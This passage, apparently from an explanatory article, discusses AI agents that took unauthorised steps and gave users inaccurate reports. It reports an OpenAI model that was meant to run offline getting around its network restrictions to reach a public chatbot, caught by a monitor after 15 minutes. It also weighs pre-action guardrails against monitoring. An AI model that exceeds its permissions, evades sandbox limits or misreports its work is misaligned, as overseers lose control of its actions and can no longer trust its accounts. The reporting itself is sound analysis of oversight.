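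None of this shows that either model had a lasting goal unrelated to its task. The unauthorised steps may just have been ways to finish the assigned work. But the written goal was clearly not the only thing directing the agent, because its training also influenced which limits it respected. A user who relies on the agent's inaccurate reports also can't tell when it has exceeded its instructions.

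A guardrail outside the model could block some of these actions, but only if it checks them before they happen. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A check before every connection might have prevented this, but it would also have delayed the harmless connections.
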